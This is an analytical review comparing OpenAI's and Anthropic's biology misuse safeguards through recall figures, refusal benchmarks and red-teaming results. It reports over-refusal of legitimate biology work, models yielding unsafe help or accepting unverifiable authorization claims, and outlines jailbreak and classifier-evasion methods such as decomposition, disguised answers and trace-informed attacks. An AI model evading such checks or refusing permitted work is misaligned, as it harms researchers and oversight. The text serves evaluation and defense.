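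### How much the misuse monitor catches

OpenAI tested the whole two-stage system for GPT-5.6 on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The set included borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, examples from conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior not seen in real use. Subject experts and OpenAI employees validated them.

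| Biology test for GPT-5.6 | Recall |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% |
| Generations | 89.7% |
| Overall | 94.8% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but it probably counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or what the model generated. If so, and if all three figures come from the same conversations, checking the generations as well as the prompts reduces the share of missed cases from 12.3% to 5.2%. This means that checking the generations catches more than half of the cases missed by checking prompts alone.

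Mistakes on the two inputs tend to occur together, though, probably because a request that looks innocent tends to receive an answer that looks innocent too. If the mistakes were independent, the system would miss only 0.123 × 0.103, or about 1.3%, instead of 5.2%. To be useful, a reasoning trace would have to help catch some of that 5.2%, and OpenAI has published no figure for the effect of adding it.

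OpenAI also didn't publish precision or a false positive rate with these results, so they don't show how many honest biologists the monitor blocks. The results can't be compared directly with the 83.8% recall of ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor, because OpenAI measured that on other examples and for the second stage alone. GPT-5.5, the previous model, is a better comparison, and OpenAI found the reasoning monitor's performance comparable to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI built Astra's evaluation in the same way and again judged the reasoning monitor comparable to GPT-5.5's.

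The card OpenAI issued for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 gives the same biology figures, but the cybersecurity figures changed slightly before general release. OpenAI may not have repeated the biology test in between. Neither card gives a separate result for chemistry, even though the monitor covers it.

To prepare for models that might reach its Critical threshold, OpenAI wrote four scenarios involving novel biological threats and consulted independent experts on them. It also shared the scenarios with selected outside organizations, whose feedback informed six proxy tasks, which stand in for steps in these scenarios. When red-teamers attempted the tasks, the safeguards had a recall of 93.5% on what OpenAI calls key prompts.

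The company describes this result as early and doesn't report how many prompts there were or how it chose the key ones. The result is encouraging because a novel threat might not resemble the known pathogens that shaped the original taxonomy. But catching the key prompts is easier than catching an entire project, most of which may be routine work. Astra stayed below OpenAI's provisional Critical thresholds on all four current tests of biological prediction, so OpenAI still designs its main safeguards around the High threshold.

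### What the models refuse on their own

The monitor matters less if the model refuses hazardous requests without it. OpenAI tests the model without the monitor on held-out synthetic prompts, red-teaming prompts and prompts from real traffic. The scores below are the share of responses that were safe or, for benign prompts, the share of prompts the model did not wrongly refuse.

| Prompts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
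|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of the benign prompts. OpenAI had reduced this to about 1% by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model had become slightly less safe on severe and dual-use prompts. Astra mostly avoided this trade-off. Compared with Sol, its unsafe responses fell from 5.7% to 0.2% on severe prompts and from 8.9% to 3.0% on dual-use prompts. Wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. That is a small absolute increase, but a company with many scientists among its customers will get complaints about it. BioTIER, SecureBio's outside test of refusals, shows the same trend.

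OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that covers a wider range of dual-use requests. It reports that Astra has a safe-completion score of 0.977 in biology with this boundary switched on. The setting lets Astra answer the same question differently depending on existing suspicions about the user, which is useful when neither the question nor the answer is suspicious in itself. OpenAI says that it applies a similar boundary to higher-risk accounts in cybersecurity, but for biology it says only that the boundary can be enabled in high-risk scenarios.

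OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, hoping that they will fail on different requests. The GPT-5.6 figures show why this is worth doing. Suppose that Sol answers 5.7% of severe prompts unsafely and the monitor misses 5.2% of hazardous cases. If these failures were independent, about 0.3% of the prompts would get through both. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 5.2%, and the model's refusals would add almost nothing. (The two rates come from different sets of examples, so neither result is an estimate of real performance.)

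### A jump from 5.8% to 97.3%

In Astra's static jailbreak test, OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts on the models without their other safeguards. Each model's score is the share of attacks it refused.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

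Attacker models, including an OpenAI system called GPT-Red, wrote the jailbreak prompts in this table specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol appears to fail on nearly all of them. A model will score very badly on attacks designed against it, however rare those attacks are, and a new model will probably do better simply because it was not the target. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, noting that Astra gets to move last. OpenAI also says that the low scores don't represent how the older models perform on real traffic.

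Some of the improvement is still real. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk prompts overall, so it must have refused at least 94.6% of those from this attacker, even if it refused all the others. Astra also refuses noticeably more than the other GPT-6 models, which are a fairer comparison than the old models because they too came after the models the prompts were originally aimed at.

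A fixed set of prompts can't show what happens when an attacker adapts, so OpenAI also used automated attackers that change their approach over several turns. It counted the model as successful only if the model avoided unsafe help on every attempt, which is a much harder standard. If a model resisted each attempt 97.3% of the time and the attempts were independent, it would have a 76% chance (0.973¹⁰) of resisting all of 10 attempts and about a 25% chance of resisting all of 50. Astra does better than earlier models on this test, but Mowshowitz notes that its worst-case rate remains far from 100%. He concludes that a determined attacker will jailbreak the model, and that the real defense is catching them through outside monitoring.

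### What the private red-teamers and the UK institute found

Red-teaming tests the model and its monitors together. Four private organizations began red-teaming GPT-5.6 on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so the limited preview started before they had finished. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them much more information than a real attacker would have, including the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch, but it doesn't report how many jailbreaks there were or how many worked in biology.

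Four private organizations also tested Astra. None found a serious jailbreak, defined as a technique that unlocks content OpenAI's policies prohibit without making the model much less capable. This is a better result than GPT-5.6's, but it is stronger evidence for the cybersecurity safeguards than for the biology ones. OpenAI can measure how capable a jailbroken model remains at hacking by running it on ExploitBench, a set of tasks whose results a computer can check. OpenAI describes no equivalent benchmark for biology, where checking whether a jailbroken answer works could require a laboratory and would itself be dangerous.

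OpenAI's automated red-teaming has a similar imbalance. For both models, it covered biology as well as cybersecurity in principle, but the detailed results concern hacking. The company used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6, and an estimated 200,000 on one measured part of the search on Astra. For Astra, the attackers could read the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI says helped them understand why attacks succeeded or failed. An outsider with raw traces would have the same advantage, which is another reason for developers to keep them private.

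The UK AI Security Institute reported universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity, not biology. It found them in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one, but the institute expected that further testing would find more.

These findings don't show that the biology safeguards failed or that they held, since OpenAI doesn't report how much of the institute's effort went into biology. The biology and cybersecurity monitors share a design, so a technique that exploited it might work on both. But the two fields are hard to compare, because the monitor for GPT-5.6 had a recall of only 80.6% on the cybersecurity test, compared with 94.8% in biology, and because most serious hacking requires long sessions with tools.

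### Accounts and repeated requests

OpenAI still assumes in its threat model that an attacker will need many answers, so it continues to review accounts that reach certain risk thresholds. In biology and chemistry, repeated attempts to get practical help that the policy prohibits, signs of malicious intent, or a pattern of requests moving towards harm can count against an account.

The consequences depend on the case and the product. OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict its access to advanced biology, or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. It reserves suspensions and bans for more serious cases. These intermediate steps reduce the harm from false flags, because a virologist who is wrongly flagged several times doesn't have to lose the account. OpenAI concedes that enforcement against accounts remains a "coarse tool" in a field where the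 same work can be good or bad.

Software companies that build products on OpenAI's models are a further complication, because one account may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI lets these customers attach a safety identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. If a customer doesn't supply identifiers, it is harder to tell which requests came from the same person.

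Enforcement is the part of the system best suited to catching decomposition, but if an attacker asks only permitted questions, there are no blocked answers to count. The reference to a pattern of escalation and GPT-5.6's automated checks across conversations suggest that OpenAI looks for more than blocked answers. For Astra, OpenAI says it gave its monitors more context on high-risk users, but it describes this as a way to catch cyber abuse.

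Astra's safety context feature combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message typically reveals the user's intent, but reports no similar test for biology. Detecting a biology project split across conversations is a similar problem, though a person in distress is probably easier to recognize from scattered remarks than a scientist with bad intentions.

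### Trusted access for biologists

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme, which grew out of its earlier Life Science Special Access programme, is for legitimate researchers whose work the monitor obstructs. It gives vetted organizations access to higher-risk biological outputs from the company's main models. OpenAI considers the institution and its intended use before granting access, and limits permissions to that kind of work. It still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous categories of help.

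The monitor may allow advice for a vetted laboratory that it would block for anyone else, because the laboratory's honesty has already been judged outside the conversation. An institution can show that it exists, employs scientists and has a reason to do the work. A chatbot doesn't have this evidence, so in its reasoning trace it can only repeat or question what the user has typed.

Vetting creates its own risks, because an employee of an approved laboratory could misuse the laboratory's access, or an outsider could steal an account. In either case, the permitted advice would look the same as advice given for legitimate work. OpenAI's biological threat model for Astra includes insiders as threat actors. Its cybersecurity threat model also lists compromised accounts and work outside the approved scope as dangers among trusted users.

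The programme also leaves out scientists without a suitable institution. OpenAI describes the biology programme as one for organizations, whereas in cybersecurity individuals can verify their identity and request trusted access themselves. An independent researcher, or one whose employer hasn't applied, therefore faces the same restrictions as the general public.

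## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

OpenAI's monitor uses a reasoning model to place each response in a taxonomy. Anthropic also starts from a written policy, but uses it to generate training examples for its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method, and Anthropic has since rebuilt the system around it.

### From a list of rules to a classifier

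The policy lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content that are permitted and forbidden. Anthropic calls it a constitution, a word it also uses for the separate document on how Claude should behave. A constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids content about purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are essential for limiting wrongful refusals because they supply harmless examples near the boundary with forbidden content.

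Anthropic turns the list into a classifier in four steps.

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes questions that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Anthropic varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks, some of which run over several turns.
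4. Anthropic trains language models on the results, along with a pool of harmless questions from contractors.

When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for real attackers to provide examples. But models generated most of the training text, so it may not resemble what real users type.

The 2025 system had an input classifier that read the prompt and an output classifier that read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. Training penalised the error in this estimate at every token. The system stopped the answer as soon as the estimate passed a threshold, so it didn't have to hold back the whole text while it checked.

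### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues designed the system to stop universal jailbreaks. They count a jailbreak as universal only if it works reliably on the vast majority of questions in a field and produces detailed, specific answers. They reason that a novice can't check whether an answer is right, needs help with many different steps, and can't do much with general knowledge.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, with a central estimate of 4,720 hours. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and nobody got more than six when Anthropic required detail similar to the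 unguarded model's.

One submission seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the software around the classifier let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The UK AI Security Institute found similar faults in OpenAI's product.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then trained a version that used less computing power, with a constitution for chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the prompts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing power required by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 of the 5,000 conversations measured, was not statistically significant.

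In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. It is one of the few public safeguard tests specifically about chemistry. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the demonstration. No one got past all eight questions in the first five days, after which four participants succeeded. Anthropic judged one of their four methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

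Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which sets out the case for releasing models with these classifiers, adds that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The answers that passed were also less detailed. Averaged over the eight questions, they earned about 69% as many points on the grading rubric as an unguarded model's answers. But participants moved on once they had passed, so the jailbreaks may have been able to produce better answers. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded ones.

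The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. However, the classifiers Anthropic deployed that May were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to defeat.

### Why an answer needs its conversation

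Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get around the older design in two ways, by breaking harmful content into pieces or by getting the model to disguise its answers as harmless. An output classifier that reads only the answer cannot recognise a meaning that depends on what the user wrote earlier, and an input classifier does not read the model's response.

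These attacks also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The gap between these two scores worries the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces performance even less.

Anthropic's remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the conversation that led to it. It first checks the prompt alone, then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The existing input classifier worked well when it was given the response too, so Anthropic didn't have to train a new kind of model. However, the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, since a larger model now had to read all the output.

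The exchange classifier can catch answers that look harmless on their own but are visibly harmful when read with the question. It is much less effective against a convincing cover story or requests that a user has spread over several conversations.

### The probe and the text classifier

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues first put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The small classifier screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it. As in OpenAI's two-stage monitor, the first stage can be oversensitive because the second stage checks whatever it escalates. But the first stage still accounted for about 77% of the system's compute, because even a small language model uses a lot when it has to process all traffic.

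The final version replaces that first stage with an activation probe, which reuses numbers that Claude has already computed while writing. At each token, the probe calculates

*p* = σ(*W*ᵀψ + *b*),

where ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *W* and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

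Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange may start with several harmless sentences, and a naive method would train the probe to give those high scores too. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one isolated high score would not trigger a flag. In training, they also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it was barely penalized for giving a harmless opening low scores.

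On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, slightly more than a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did, which would be a serious fault if the probe made the decision alone.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier and combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either part because their errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers. OpenAI also pairs text and activation classifiers, but only to decide whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject. Anthropic's probe screens for harm in the first stage, so an ordinary question about a virus doesn't have to go to the second.

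Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the new system, also argues that a probe is harder to fool, because tricking a model into writing something is easier than controlling its internal states. That is plausible, though a convincing lie may still fool the probe, as it may fool OpenAI's probes.

### Costs, refusals and what attackers still found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with human red-teamers, who tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half as many rubric points as an unguarded model's answer. A technique that drew harmful answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and one that did so for all eight counted as a universal jailbreak.

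| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

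Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on very few discoveries. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about one time in four. For the final design, the chance would be about one in seven. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards partway through. These counts alone don't establish that the newer designs are stronger, though there are good reasons to expect that they are.

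Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025, but its more recent version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The last step greatly reduced the compute needed but slightly increased refusals. Anthropic measured the 0.05% on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026. In a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the refusals were correct, so precision on real traffic is unknown.

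Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. They found four techniques that got the model to answer all eight questions under the older design, after 27 hours on average, and one under the single-exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

A design can have universal jailbreaks even if participants in the bounty programme find none. They also found none for the design with two text classifiers, but experts working outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

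An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared the company's automated red-teaming system with the people in its bounty programmes. Both had attacked three generations of deployed biology classifiers with the same eight questions, giving 24 combinations of question and classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic hasn't published how complete the answers were, so the comparison doesn't show that the system found a universal jailbreak. It does mean that hours of human effort are now a poor measure of how long a classifier would withstand a well-equipped attacker.

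### Biology and chemistry on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's main biology classifiers originally blocked a narrow set of weapons-related requests. That changed in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 is for vetted users and has some of the safeguards lifted.

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would need in order to develop new ones. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

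Anthropic therefore kept the narrow classifiers and added much broader ones, which at launch covered most requests about biology and chemistry. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives two reasons: well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research, and models have become better at real scientific tasks. For example, Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy.

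When a broad classifier fires in Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude Opus model answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The developer interface blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category, although developers can choose to have an Opus model answer there too. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the new safeguards, including those for hacking and for copying the model's abilities.

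This fallback makes a false alarm much less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. But a real attacker's dual-use question may also go to a capable model, and the protection then depends on how much less knowledge that model has. Anthropic runs its narrow classifiers on all its recent leading models, so they should still block an Opus answer that plainly concerns a weapon.

The broad classifiers were too strict for many ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution in August to permit more harmless uses, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Health questions, education and clinical work benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.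 Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier now misses more of them.

Anthropic says it blocks whole subjects because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also look dangerous. For example, the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Like OpenAI's policy on dual-use laboratory help, a subject-based rule doesn't require guessing the user's purpose. Scientists who need more access can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals looser safeguards.

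Fable 5.1 followed in September with the same biological safeguards. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the underlying model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The model was also more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. Both findings cover harmful requests in general, but they suggest that the classifiers need to block more harmful responses.

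Anthropic now requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. A software flag meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation.

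Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use. This is reassuring about openly harmful requests. According to The Next Web, however, the check covered the human side of the conversations, so it would have been less likely to catch harm that became clear only in Claude's answers.

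Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely. Mowshowitz goes further in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), saying that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

### Do the classifiers read Claude's thinking?

It is unclear from Anthropic's descriptions whether the classifiers cover Claude's reasoning trace, which Anthropic calls its thinking. The 2025 safeguards report describes monitoring "model inputs and outputs in real-time", and the August 2026 post describes detecting requests and harmful outputs. "Outputs" might mean everything Claude generates or only the answer the user receives. The system card's account of Fable 5's new classifiers explains what they do when they fire, but not whether thinking can trigger them.

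The probe would be the easiest part to extend to Claude's thinking, because it scores tokens as Claude generates them, and Claude computes activations for its thinking just as it does for its answer. Cunningham and colleagues don't specify whether the scored tokens already include thinking. Even if Anthropic runs the probe only on the answer, some information from the thinking may reach the probe, since the activations for each word of the answer depend partly on the text before it.

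A text classifier would be harder to adapt. The published training method produces questions and answers, not thinking. Claude may mention something hazardous in its thinking because it is deciding to leave it out of its answer. A classifier trained only on answers could mistake that for harmful help and block a safe reply. Anthropic would need examples of thinking that leads to safe answers as well as thinking that leads to dangerous ones.

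A model's thinking might be more useful in the slower checks that Anthropic runs after a conversation. The safeguards report describes offline classifiers that can be more powerful than the real-time ones because they have fewer limits on time and computing. Their false alarms also needn't interrupt anyone. But the report doesn't specify whether these classifiers process thinking either, and Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of any of its misuse classifiers with and without access to thinking.

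## Outside tests by SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI and Anthropic produced most of the figures so far, using their own examples and their own definitions of what is dangerous. Two outside organizations have tested models from several companies. SecureBio asks models biology questions and counts the refusals, which shows what people can get simply by asking. The UK AI Security Institute has experts attack the safeguards and measures how long it takes to bypass them.

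### How BioTIER counts refusals

SecureBio's refusal test has 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides them into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk ("Catastrophe Avoidance") | 249 | Nobody, except vetted people who test safeguards |
| Dual-use ("Biomedical DURC") | 149 | Verified researchers only |
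| Benign ("Related Biology") | 144 | Everyone |

A model that is open to the public should refuse all 398 requests in the first two sets. Ten of the 24 benign themes are close to the boundary between benign and harmful requests. They cover harmless or widely known facts about subjects such as virology and biosafety, so a model that reacts to alarming words will refuse some of these questions.

A refusal can take two forms. In a full block, the developer's interface returns a signal that the request was refused or filtered. If the interface returns text instead, three small AI models vote on whether it contains the specific information the user asked for. The answer counts as a "soft" refusal if it declines the request or gives only general background, but not if it provides even part of the information, however many warnings it includes.

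If a model returns an empty answer but a readable reasoning trace, the three judge models grade the trace as the answer. This makes sense because a user who can read the trace sees any hazardous detail in it. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their raw traces, so BioTIER can't detect hazardous detail in them.

SecureBio reports the share of benign questions answered as a separate score, because a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score on the 398 dangerous requests. Even if SecureBio pooled all the prompts, that model would be right 73% of the time, while being useless to biologists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* identifies clinicians, students, teachers and researchers as the people harmed when a model refuses whenever in doubt.

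### Astra, Sol and other companies' models

GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the 398 requests that SecureBio thinks a public model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered about 68 of them and Sol about 135. Astra answered 95.3% of the 144 benign questions and Sol 99%, a difference of only five or six questions. The improvement in refusals is therefore much better established than the size of the increase in wrongful refusals, although OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra wrongly refuses more often than Sol.

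The table adds results for other models from Marshall and colleagues, who tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026.

| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Benign questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| Grok 4.20 (May) | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 67.2% | 98–100% |
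| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (May) | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

Anthropic's large models refused more of the dangerous requests than the other models did, and also more of the benign ones. Most of the benign questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were close to the boundary with dangerous ones, so Sonnet's 76.3% answer rate on benign questions doesn't mean that it would refuse a quarter of ordinary biology students' questions. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the dangerous requests. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, refused 47.1%.

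More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that Beam, a model from another developer, refused 62.9% of the high-risk prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones. A good safeguard would refuse a larger share of the high-risk prompts, but with so few prompts the gap could be due to chance.

Each score describes a service on a particular date and may not hold a month later. Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models on 2 July, using the same prompts and grading. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%, but GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's drop within weeks was nearly as large as the difference between Sol and Astra.

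Gemini refused 28 percentage points more of the dangerous requests in July than in May, while its score on benign questions moved by no more than about two points. None of its refusals were full blocks in May, but almost all were in July. Google may have changed other things at the same time, but the result suggests that a filter outside the model can catch many direct requests without much effect on general questions. OpenAI hasn't published how many of Astra's refusals were full blocks, so it is unknown how much of the 82.9% came from its monitor.

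Nearly all the models also shared a gap in one high-risk theme, whose subject SecureBio keeps secret. This theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. The most likely explanation for so many companies missing the same subject is that their policies don't cover it. If so, a monitor that read the reasoning trace would do no better, because it would recognize the subject and allow the prompt.

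### Why developers' own figures are higher

In OpenAI's own test for GPT-5.6, the misuse monitor caught 94.8% of hazardous biology cases. If it had done as well on BioTIER's 398 dangerous requests, Sol would have answered at most about 21 of them, even if the model itself had refused none. Sol answered about 135. Either the monitor performs much worse on SecureBio's prompts, or OpenAI doesn't consider many of those answers hazardous.

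The second explanation probably accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI allows general explanations of dual-use subjects, but BioTIER counts an answer to a conceptual question as a failure if it contains what the user asked for. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, which mainly refuse practical ones. BioTIER also doesn't assess whether an answer is correct or useful. SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers the model gave varied substantially in risk.

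The two figures also measure different events. OpenAI's recall figure counts what the monitor flagged, while on BioTIER a vague but polite answer counts as a success even if no monitor noticed the request. A company could therefore score well on BioTIER and still have no record of a user who keeps making such requests.

BioTIER's prompts are single English messages without jailbreaks. Some place the request inside a research scenario, which tests disguise to some extent, but none spread it over a conversation. Toxins are the only chemistry they cover, though SecureBio plans to add more. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether biology safeguards work or to compare them between models.

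### The cost to working biologists

BioTIER suggests that most models rarely refuse harmless questions, but tests built around laboratory research are less reassuring. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones.

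GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's benign questions, but OpenAI's interface blocked it on 40% of these routine tasks, according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. LatchBio makes software for biologists and helped create the test. Some of the routine tasks involve engineering viruses or toxins, so OpenAI may have intended to withhold that help from unvetted users. Still, the contrast shows that the safeguards interrupt scientists working with pathogens much more often than people with general questions.

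LatchBio also found that refusals seemed to depend on the surface wording of a task, which would explain why the same safeguards can block honest work and miss a disguised hazard. Grok 4.6, which LatchBio tested later, was the only model to get more than half of each kind of task right.

A model's measured refusal rate can vary greatly with the choice of prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) uses 47 groups of three prompts that keep the task the same and vary only the biological risk. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these prompts. On the *RefusalBench* results page, nine models refuse at least 95% of a separate set of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusals of benign prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. On BioTIER, however, Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous requests and answered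 almost all the benign ones. Different wording could explain this, as could differences in the services the two teams used to access the model. In either case, a laboratory can't rely on one benchmark to predict how often a model will refuse its work.

### How long experts need to break in

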